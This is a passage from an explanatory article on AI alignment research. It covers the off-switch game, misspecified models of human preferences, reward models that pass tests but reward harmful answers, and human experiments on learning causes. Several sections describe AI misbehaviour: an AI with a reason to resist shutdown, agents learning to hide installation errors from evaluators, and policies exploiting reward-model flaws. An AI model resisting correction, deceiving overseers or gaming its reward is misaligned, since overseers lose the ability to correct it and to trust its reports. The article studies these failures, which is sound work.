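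In the article's example, an AI has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. Suppose the AI scores 1 for following the correct theory and 0 otherwise. Guessing between the two remaining theories then has an expected score of 0.5. If people would score 0.6 without the AI, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But the AI could score nearly 1 by evading the switch, finding out which theory is true and then acting on it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

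People would get what they wanted if one of the three theories were true, but otherwise the AI would still become certain of one of them, and people's protests would only help it choose between paperclips and staples. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He adds that a small error might not matter, since an AI that achieved 99.9% of what people value would probably still do far better than they could alone. He also argues that an uncertain AI would ask permission even to keep observing, unless observing was sure to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would, once it had finished learning, settle on goals far from human values.

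Other defenders of the approach agree with Russell that the missing hypothesis causes the problem. They suggest starting from a very broad set of goals, such as every goal a computer program could describe, though calculating with such a set may be impossible in practice. They argue that if the set includes the true goal, a more capable AI will make fewer mistakes about whether people would benefit from shutting it down. Critics largely accept this diagnosis but think it supports their side. They want an off switch in case designers fail to write a learning procedure that arrives at the right goal, and they object that the defenders assume the designers have succeeded.

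The file assistant's behaviour supports the critics on this point. It was willing to ask at a probability of 0.6 but not at 0.999, and the missing hypothesis became dangerous only after the assistant had learned. Uncertainty could still be useful for a long time if AI systems learn slowly enough for people to improve the list of goals.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Even an assistant with the true goal on its list can misread a person, because it has to assume something about how goals lead to actions. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An assistant that assumes she knew will conclude that she wanted a walk.

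In one simulation, an assistant watches Alice put off a tedious task, such as writing a paper, until the last of nine days. The assistant's first model assumes that people act rationally apart from random slips. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days the assistant is very confident that Alice does not care about it. When she finishes on the last day, the assistant's estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to its starting value, because it now attributes all her behaviour to random slips. With a second model, which allows for the human tendency to give too much weight to the present, the assistant never becomes confident that she does not care.

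A model that is wrong about a person's goals can predict her behavior better than a nearly correct one. Suppose she does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal but has small errors elsewhere may be less accurate, in which case a developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the first. That model would predict that she would continue the boring task even if offered a shortcut to the goal.

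*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how accurate the assumed model of behaviour has to be. It analyses the three most common assumptions: that people act optimally, that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that they act as randomly as they can while still doing well. For each, it derives the exact conditions under which a mismatch with real behaviour leads to a wrong reward. Very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. One such error is a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person values a reward less the longer she has to wait for it.

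Suppose someone is just willing to make an effort today, with a disutility of 1, for a result that arrives in 100 days. If she discounts by 1% a day, the result is worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to her. An assistant that assumes 2% a day will infer a value of 7.5, and one that assumes 5% will infer 169, although all three rates explain her choice equally well.

Some mistakes are much less harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she prefers flashy packaging and higher prices.

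Simulated people demonstrated routes through grids that contained lava. The experiment compared a robot that had false assumptions about the available routes with one that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means the false assumptions happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot thought she could choose | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her real options | 0.04 |
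| Yes | All her real options and some others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of her real options and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All her real options and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of her real options and some others | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel out, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this is not a coincidence. The person demonstrates the best route in both cases, so the robot sees the same demonstration. Swapping the real and assumed options turns the robot's loss into an equal gain. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero, although the mistake can still do harm in a particular case.

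The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst of the routes the robot considers. For example, she might have only two long routes through lava and take the slightly better one. If the robot thinks she turned down several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that she likes lava and long walks. In one trial the regret reached 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume people have many options rather than few, since this makes the last case less likely. A robot can also detect some of these errors directly, when a person does something it had assumed was impossible.

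### What behaviour alone cannot show

With the right hypothesis on its list, the file assistant could have learned the truth by noticing that the woman deleted only duplicates. In other cases the true explanation is already on the list and no behaviour can single it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

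p(R) = π

Many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and choose what she likes. She may hate it and always choose what she likes least. Or she may have no preferences and drink it out of fixed habit. Each explanation can extend to everything she does, so an observer who knew how she would behave in every situation still could not choose between them.

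Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem then applies, with the person's behaviour in place of the corrupted reward signal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A realistic account of the woman has to describe her tastes and biases, while the account in which she has no preferences needs little more than a description of her behaviour. The account in which she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want is about as long as the realistic one, since it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. The argument is not fully formal, because program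 length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that makes the realistic account the shortest.

If behaviour is the assistant's only data, it cannot detect that its list of possible human goals leaves out the true one, and a longer list will not correct the error. The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which state what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would continue even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of situations, but people doubt it because of what they know about addiction.

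Language models have learned much of this shared knowledge from text, so some older worries look dated. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind recalls worrying that a robot told to tidy a room would knock down a house of cards. Language models can now infer that the owner probably wants to keep it. But developers mostly train models on human feedback, and they lack a reliable way to turn a model's knowledge of what people want into its goal. Asking the model did not always work either. In one of her examples, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the plan when it had to answer only yes or no. Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward. This protects them from relying on features that merely happened to accompany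 good answers in training, but she adds that it does not protect them from systematically biased feedback.

### Robots that notice a missing goal

An assistant can sometimes discover that its list is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a robot arm that estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. The robot assumes that a person chooses a movement x with probability proportional to

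exp(−β × cost of x under hypothesis θ)

Here θ is a possible goal, and β measures how consistently the person pursues it. If β is 0, her movements look random to the robot, and if β is large, she nearly always chooses the movement that best serves θ. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues let the robot learn β together with θ, so a low β for every goal on its list suggests that the true goal is missing.

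In a small example, a robot carrying a cup can take four routes. Its two hypotheses are that its owner wants the cup close to the table and that she wants it away from her laptop. She actually wants it away from her body, and she keeps pushing the arm onto a route that suits this goal. Under the table hypothesis, the best route has a penalty of 0, hers has 0.5 and the other two have 1. Under the laptop hypothesis, another route has a penalty of 0, and hers and the other two have 1. One version of the robot fixes β at 3, and the other starts with equal probabilities for β = 0 and β = 3.

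| Corrections | Belief in "close to the table", fixed β | Belief in "close to the table", learned β | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 59% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 53% | 93% |

The first robot becomes as sure of a false goal as the file assistant did, while the second concludes from the same corrections that neither goal explains them.

Bobu and colleagues report the same pattern for a seven-jointed robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features, which were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. To make the calculation manageable, they compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled movements. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the goal and gave β its highest value. After a real person's less precise demonstration, it still identified the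 goal but gave β a lower value. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among its features, it spread its belief almost evenly over all the goals and gave β its lowest values. Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for people who push the arm while it is moving, and tested it in a user study.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. They tested it only on movement tasks with a few features. If a missing goal leads to nearly the same movements as a known one, the robot will mistake the difference for a slight imprecision. A richer list of hypotheses makes this more likely, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction, and the robot needs many varied corrections before no hypothesis fits them all. This complicates the advice to give robots more features, because a longer list is more likely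 to include the true goal but makes it harder to notice when that goal is missing.

The robot must also decide what to do when it cannot explain a correction. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or ignore the correction and continue its task. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but the person still does not get what she wants. A low β can mean either that the robot's list is incomplete or that the person is acting at random, and in the off-switch game a machine has less reason to defer to a person who acts at random.

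Milli and colleagues choose obedience instead. Their robot follows its first ten orders and checks, for each order on its own, whether its best estimate of the person's preferences would recommend the same action. With the right features, the two actions should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot concludes that it is missing features and continues to obey. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

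Like the tests a learner can run on its own model, this one can only use differences that the robot can represent. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one when it decides to act. The person chooses the good action every time. The robot records that she did what it predicted, passes the test with perfect accuracy, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every order to shut down.

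## A reward model that is accurate on test data and harmful when optimised

An assistant with a short list of possible goals may be unable to represent what a person wants. Developers of language models reduce this problem by training a reward model, a large neural network that can express a wide range of scoring rules, and testing it on human judgements left out of its training data. A reward model can pass this test and still produce a harmful policy, because the test mostly covers answers that the language model already gives, and training the language model to score well changes those answers.

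### How developers train, test and use a reward model

The training data are comparisons. A person or an automated judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula

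P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, A has a 62% chance of winning.

Developers usually test a reward model's accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as the share of pairs of answers the model ranks in the right order. Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The best model scored 84 out of 100, compared with about 25 for guessing.

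The language model then learns by reinforcement to give answers that score highly. Since the reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar answers, developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − β × D(new policy, starting policy)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to study image generators:

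new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

### One harmful answer in 10,000

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 times. The harmful answer is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.5. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the harmful one 1.0, so its average error on the chatbot's answers is only 0.0001. A test with 1,000 pairs of the chatbot's answers would contain no harmful answer 82% of the time. If one did turn up, the reward model would usually rank only one pair wrongly.

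With a penalty of 0.1, the harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 and the other answers have a combined weight of 0.9999 × e⁵ ≈ 148. The harmful answer therefore makes up about 1.5% of the new policy's outputs.

| Penalty β | Harmful share of outputs | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 |
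| 0.05 | 69% | 0.844 | 0.156 |
| 0.0325 | 99.8% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 has such a large effect because it squares the harmful answer's advantage over each of the others, raising it from a factor of about 150 to about 22,000. Malik and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.0325 in their own training runs. The effect of a penalty depends on how widely the scores are spread, so those runs were not necessarily in similar danger.

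Making the harmful answer rarer gives little protection. An answer with starting probability p needs a score advantage of β ln(1/p) to make up more than half of the outputs. With a penalty β of 0.05, that advantage is 0.46 for an answer initially given once in 10,000 outputs and 0.69 for one given once in a million. The rarer answer needs an advantage only 50% larger, and it adds far less to the test error.

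This starts as an untried-option error, because people would recognise the harmful answer if they saw it, but the chatbot almost never produces it. After training with a penalty of 0.05, anyone who read three answers would have a 97% chance of seeing a harmful one. With a penalty of 0.1, they would have to read 47 answers for an even chance, so the milder failure is harder to notice. Developers who watch only the average score will see it rise in both cases.

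### When a low test error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a reward model that is accurate on test data can still lead to a harmful policy. They define a training distribution as safe if optimising every reward model with an error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is the average gap between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. The regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and the worst.

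Their first theorem is encouraging. If the training distribution gives every action in every state some probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make it safe. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, and eventually the best policy for one is good enough for the other. The distribution is certainly safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

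R is the true reward, J is the total reward a policy earns, and γ is the discount rate. Together, the terms in γ, J and R are at most about 0.7. If the rarest action makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the error must be below about 7 in 100 million. Fluri and colleagues show that no bound of this form could allow an error more than √2 times as large. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest are far less likely than one in a million, so in practice a reward model can't be accurate enough for the guarantee to apply.

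For a fixed error ε, a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the states and actions it uses make up less than a fraction ε of the data. The proof uses a reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on those states and actions, where it gives the highest possible score. The model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, so its average error is below ε. The bad policy earns the highest score at every step, so it is optimal for this reward model.

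Sometimes no training distribution is safe. If ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that share no states and actions, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, however the developers collect it. In a chatbot example from Lukas Fluri's summary of the work, a reward model learns to favour refusals when users ask how to build a bomb. But a harmful answer can come in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Developers cannot cover all the styles well, and a false high score for one of them would barely affect the test error.

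### What the penalty guarantees

Similar results hold when training penalises straying from the starting policy. If the data cover every combination of state and action and the error is small enough, training is guaranteed to produce a policy with less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best under the penalised true reward. But the data distribution is unsafe if some deterministic policy does as badly as possible and its states and actions make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where C depends on the environment, the penalty and L. This requires the data to cover the bad policy even less than in the case without a penalty, because the reward model's error must now be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

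Fluri and colleagues also prove a version for the standard method of training language models, with comparisons and a Kullback-Leibler penalty. It has two conditions:

- The starting policy gives every answer some probability.
- For every prompt there is an answer with a low true reward, below (1 − L) × the best + L × the worst, and a sufficiently low starting probability.

Comparisons between the starting policy's own answers are then an unsafe training distribution for any mix of prompts. The second condition probably holds for real language models because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

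These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Neural networks usually do better than their worst case, and Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Without a penalty, one can calculate exactly which distributions are safe, but only if the true reward is known.

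### What happens in practice

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of using those models. They first tested best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87. Best-of-16 can choose only among answers that the starting policy already gives, so it would pick the harmful answer in the example above just 0.16% of the time.

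Benchmark scores were much less predictive of policy quality when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

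Other work documents the predicted failure more directly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a robotics reward model whose overall results masked errors on the cases that optimisation made more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that errors about the best answers matter most. This fits the formula for the trained policy, because an answer with a mistakenly low score only becomes rarer.

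### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, the human judgements have been correct but the reward model has generalised badly from them. The judgements can also be wrong. The GPT-4o episode involved users who liked flattery, but evaluators who want only good work can also mislead a reward model if they cannot see everything the agent did.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log does not mention the software, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

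Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user does not know anything needs fixing. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance the agent hid a failure, so she values it at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

| Strategy | True average | Average in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
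| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Install with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.75 |

A reward model trained on her judgements will favour hiding errors over showing them unless she believes that a silent log means a hidden failure at least 80% of the time. In simulations of an example like this, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched strategies exactly where their calculation predicted.

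Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does and she overestimates it more. Too much suspicion leads instead to overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices true reward to keep the evaluator from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce long logs that she dislikes reading. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show at least one of these two problems, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best to her.

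Testing the reward model on new judgements cannot expose the problem if the evaluators see only the same kind of log. The reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still reward the agent for hiding errors. The developers need someone to inspect the computer to detect the problem.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

Developers could interpret evaluators' judgements better if they knew what the evaluators believed, but Lang and colleagues prove that even then, unlimited comparisons may leave some ambiguity. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the instruction that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, developers can infer only their average value from her choices. Those choices are consistent with a value of 6 for both cases, but equally with a value of 2 without the instruction and 10 with it.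 An agent that learned the second set of values would hide errors.

Lang and colleagues gave the learning program a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs in four small experiments where the ordinary method had failed. The program found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led the program to hide errors.

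Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe her beliefs in terms of features, the general properties she cares about. The true value of a sequence is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she values it. She judges the sequence using the same weights, but applies them to the features she believes were present.

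Suppose an evaluator believes that two installations both work. She gives 5 points to the one with a tidy log and 4 to the one with an untidy log, so she values a tidy log at 1 point and working software at 4. If the agent hid a failure in the first installation, the developers should value it at 1 point instead of 5. They can calculate this correction from her scores, but only if they also know what she believed and what really happened.

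Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate every combination of features that can occur. If she had only judged installations that she thought both worked and had tidy logs, nobody could tell how she divided her 5 points between the two. The developers can use a broader model without knowing her exact list of features, provided it can represent everything hers can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested the idea.

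### Mistaking a means for an end

Even evaluators who see everything may judge a step by where they expect it to lead. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward model that confuses these two reasons can lead to very bad outcomes.

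Their example has three states. An ordinary state is worth 0. Each time the agent tries to leave it, it has a small chance ε of reaching a state that serves as a means, worth −1. From there it can stay or go on to the end, worth a large number M. After reaching the end it always returns to the ordinary state. The best policy keeps moving and earns on average

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the means, which it values at 1 instead of −1. Staying there earns a learned reward of 1 per step, slightly more than the agent could earn by moving on and waiting a long time for its next chance, so the agent stays forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

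When a learned reward is a weighted average of a state's reward and its value, meaning the future reward it leads to, Marklund and colleagues call the weight on value the degree of confusion. In this illustration, a weight of just over 2% is enough for the worst outcome. They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the worst outcome follows if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

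The usual way of learning a reward from comparisons can produce a measure of value instead. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and prefer the one with the better prospects. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value of each state, apart from a constant. This reward predicts people's choices exactly, so testing it on more comparisons of this kind would reveal no error. With longer sequences, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and value.

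The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and valuable but unpleasant stepping stones are easy to revisit, but they leave the general theorem to later work. They also think their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. The problem also depends on how people judge actions. If they compared each action with the best one available, and the reward model learned these judgements exactly, the best policy would stay the same.

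In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues describe a case from earlier Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the reward model valued being close to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute and nothing more once the patient is cured, so it never moves on to the longer exercises that would cure them.

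### Whether disagreement between reward models exposes the error

An ordinary reward model gives a score without any principled measure of how unsure it is. Developers can train several models and treat disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious way to combine the scores:

combined score = −β log(average of exp(−score / β))

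Suppose one reward model gives the harmful answer 1.0, another gives it 0, and both give every other answer 0.5. With β at 0.05, the harmful answer's combined score is about 0.03, well below 0.5, so training makes it even rarer. If both models give it 1.0, its combined score is 1.0 and it makes up 69% of outputs, as before.

Several experiments show that treating uncertain rewards cautiously helps. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports longer stable training and better final results when it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In simple grid worlds, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) cut reward hacking by 93.6% by giving less weight to rewards on which its models or its human raters disagreed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. A policy optimised against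 it did well without the penalty for straying that the ordinary reward model needed. All these methods depend on some sign of uncertainty about the answers that the reward model gets wrong.

Bukharin and colleagues tested how reliable that sign is. They trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and compared the models' disagreement with ratings from a stronger model, which they used as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on strange answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the reward models. Disagreement can therefore expose extreme failures but is little help in ranking normal answers.

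The same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. Adding about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples let later training run three times as long before reward hacking appeared. But the attack searches for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores low, so it will tend to miss mistakes that both make.

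Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, without further assumptions, comparing the judges' scores cannot reveal a mistake they all share. As in the mirror-world proof, if the answers' true quality changes and every judge's error changes by the opposite amount, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same.

They also measure how much independent information a group of judges provides. If J judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

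J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four real reward models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

Afrin and Shihab then had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The group overstated the quality of its choices less than single models did, and chose correct answers slightly more often. Averaging the five scores found a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge could have found one for 37%. No more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so a stronger model might give different results. The scores of two AI judges kept out of the groups had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions,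 so another AI judge is also a doubtful substitute for the truth.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes that developers use outside information to check the reward model, by comparing the highest-scoring answers with labelled outcomes. This would work well for the harmful answer that is given once in 10,000 times. Developers could sample 30,000 answers from the starting policy, score them with the reward model and read only the top ten. The sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful answer, and any harmful answers would be at the top of the ranking. For the installation agent, the check would work only if the people labelling the outcomes could see whether the software ran.

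## People and machines that are wrong about what their own actions do

A perfect reward model would not help an agent that is wrong about which of its actions lead to which outcomes, because the agent would know what to avoid but not how. Psychologists have studied people in this position with a computer game in which one of two equally rewarding options also makes the player lose points. Machine-learning researchers have found similar errors in programs that learn by imitating experts and in programs whose actions something else can override.

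### The Planets and Pirates game

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021), psychology students clicked on two planets to earn points. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two three-minute rounds, the researchers warned the players about pirates and ran three more rounds. Clicking on one planet now also had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship, which appeared 1.5 seconds later and stole a fifth of the player's points six seconds after that. Clicking on the other planet had the same chance of bringing a friendly ship, which did nothing. The ships looked different, but nobody told the players which ship was hostile or which planet attracted it. For half of the ships, players could buy a shield for 50 points.

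Without a shield, a click on the pirate planet on average earned 50 points and lost 4% of the player's total (0.2 × 0.2). It was therefore a bad choice for anyone with more than 1,250 points, which took only 13 successful clicks to earn.

Of 245 students, 135 passed the attention checks. By the last round, 43 of them strongly preferred the safe planet, while the other 92 still clicked on both planets about equally. The two groups made about the same number of clicks overall, but the 43 gained points during the pirate rounds and the 92 roughly broke even.

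After each round, the players rated how they felt about everything in the game and estimated how often one thing led to another. The two groups disliked the attacks equally, and both knew which ship attacked. But only the players who avoided the pirate planet had a clear idea that it brought the pirate ship. The others had at best a weak sense of which planet brought which ship.

These players' beliefs were false but consistent with one another. For each of the two ships, the researchers multiplied a player's estimate of how often a planet brought that ship by her estimate of how often that ship attacked. They added the two results to predict how often she thought the planet led to attacks, and the prediction was close to what players said when asked directly.

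A player can hold a false belief of this kind and still make accurate overall forecasts. Suppose a click on one planet brings the pirate ship 20% of the time and a click on the other never does, but she thinks the rate is 10% for both. If she clicks on both equally often, pirate ships follow 10% of her clicks, so her overall forecast is calibrated. This is an unused-evidence error, because she clicks on both planets and could compare the results. If her belief were true, the chance of seeing no pirate ship in 50 clicks on the safe planet would be about 0.5%.

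### Telling players the true cause

In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), players completed three pirate rounds and then read a message with diagrams explaining which planet had been attracting the ship that stole their points. They had to pass a short test on this before they could play a final round. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, repeated the experiment with people from 24 countries.

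| Experiment | What differed between players | Avoided the pirate planet before the message | Avoided it only after the message | Kept clicking on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 167 players | Ship appeared after 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| 2023, 143 players | 10%, 20% or 40% chance of a ship | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| 2023, 94 players | 10% chance of a ship and 40% loss, or 40% chance and 10% loss | 33 | 39 | 22 |
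| 2025, 267 players | 10% chance of a ship and 40% loss, or 40% chance and 10% loss | 70 | 126 | 71 |

In the 2023 experiments, 300 players had not learned by themselves to avoid the pirate planet. Once told the cause, 191 of them (64%) changed their behaviour and 109 persisted. In 2025, 126 (again 64%) changed and 71 persisted. The players who persisted cut back a little after the message but never avoided the planet much.

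Players whose ships appeared as soon as they clicked did no better than the others, so the delay between a click and its ship does not seem to explain the confusion. The delay could have mattered because players clicked about 47 times a minute, and with a delay of 1.5 seconds they had usually clicked again before the ship appeared.

When ships were rare, players avoided the pirate planet less and were more likely to persist after the message. But because only the chance of a ship varied, rarer ships also meant smaller average losses. Players lost an average of 2% of their points per click at a 10% chance of a ship, and 8% at a 40% chance. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which every player lost an average of 4% per click, through either rare, severe attacks or frequent, mild ones. Players who faced the rare, severe attacks still learned less and persisted more. People therefore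 find a rare harm harder to connect to its cause, even when the average loss is the same.

It is less clear why some players persisted after passing a test on the right answer. On average, they continued to blame the safe planet for some of the attacks. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest they may have distrusted information that contradicted their own experience. They may also have felt less need to change. Among players with a 20% chance of a ship, those who later persisted had gained an average of about 270 points in the round before the message, while those who later changed had lost about 315. But this difference explained only about 5% of the variation in who persisted.

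Many of the players who persisted corrected their beliefs but did not change what they did. Zeng and colleagues asked players after each round which division of clicks would have earned the most points. After the message, the persisting players' beliefs about the planets became somewhat more accurate, but their beliefs about the best strategy did not change to match. A false belief about what their actions did explains why these players went wrong at first, but not fully why they continued. Some of the language models that Nik Khah tested behaved similarly when they followed a reporter they had just identified as a liar.

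Six months later, 128 of the players played again, with the planets and ships reassigned at random. Most behaved as they had the first time. Players' earlier behaviour predicted their later behaviour better than questionnaires about flexible thinking, habits and drinking did, though far from perfectly.

### Greed, indifference and habit as explanations

The game grew out of an experiment with rats. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (2019), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. Later, one lever also set off a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in a foot shock, at most about once a minute. The other set off a harmless signal on the same schedule. After six daily one-hour sessions, 15 rats had learned to avoid the shock lever while still using the safe one. The other 33 pressed both levers a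 little less than before.

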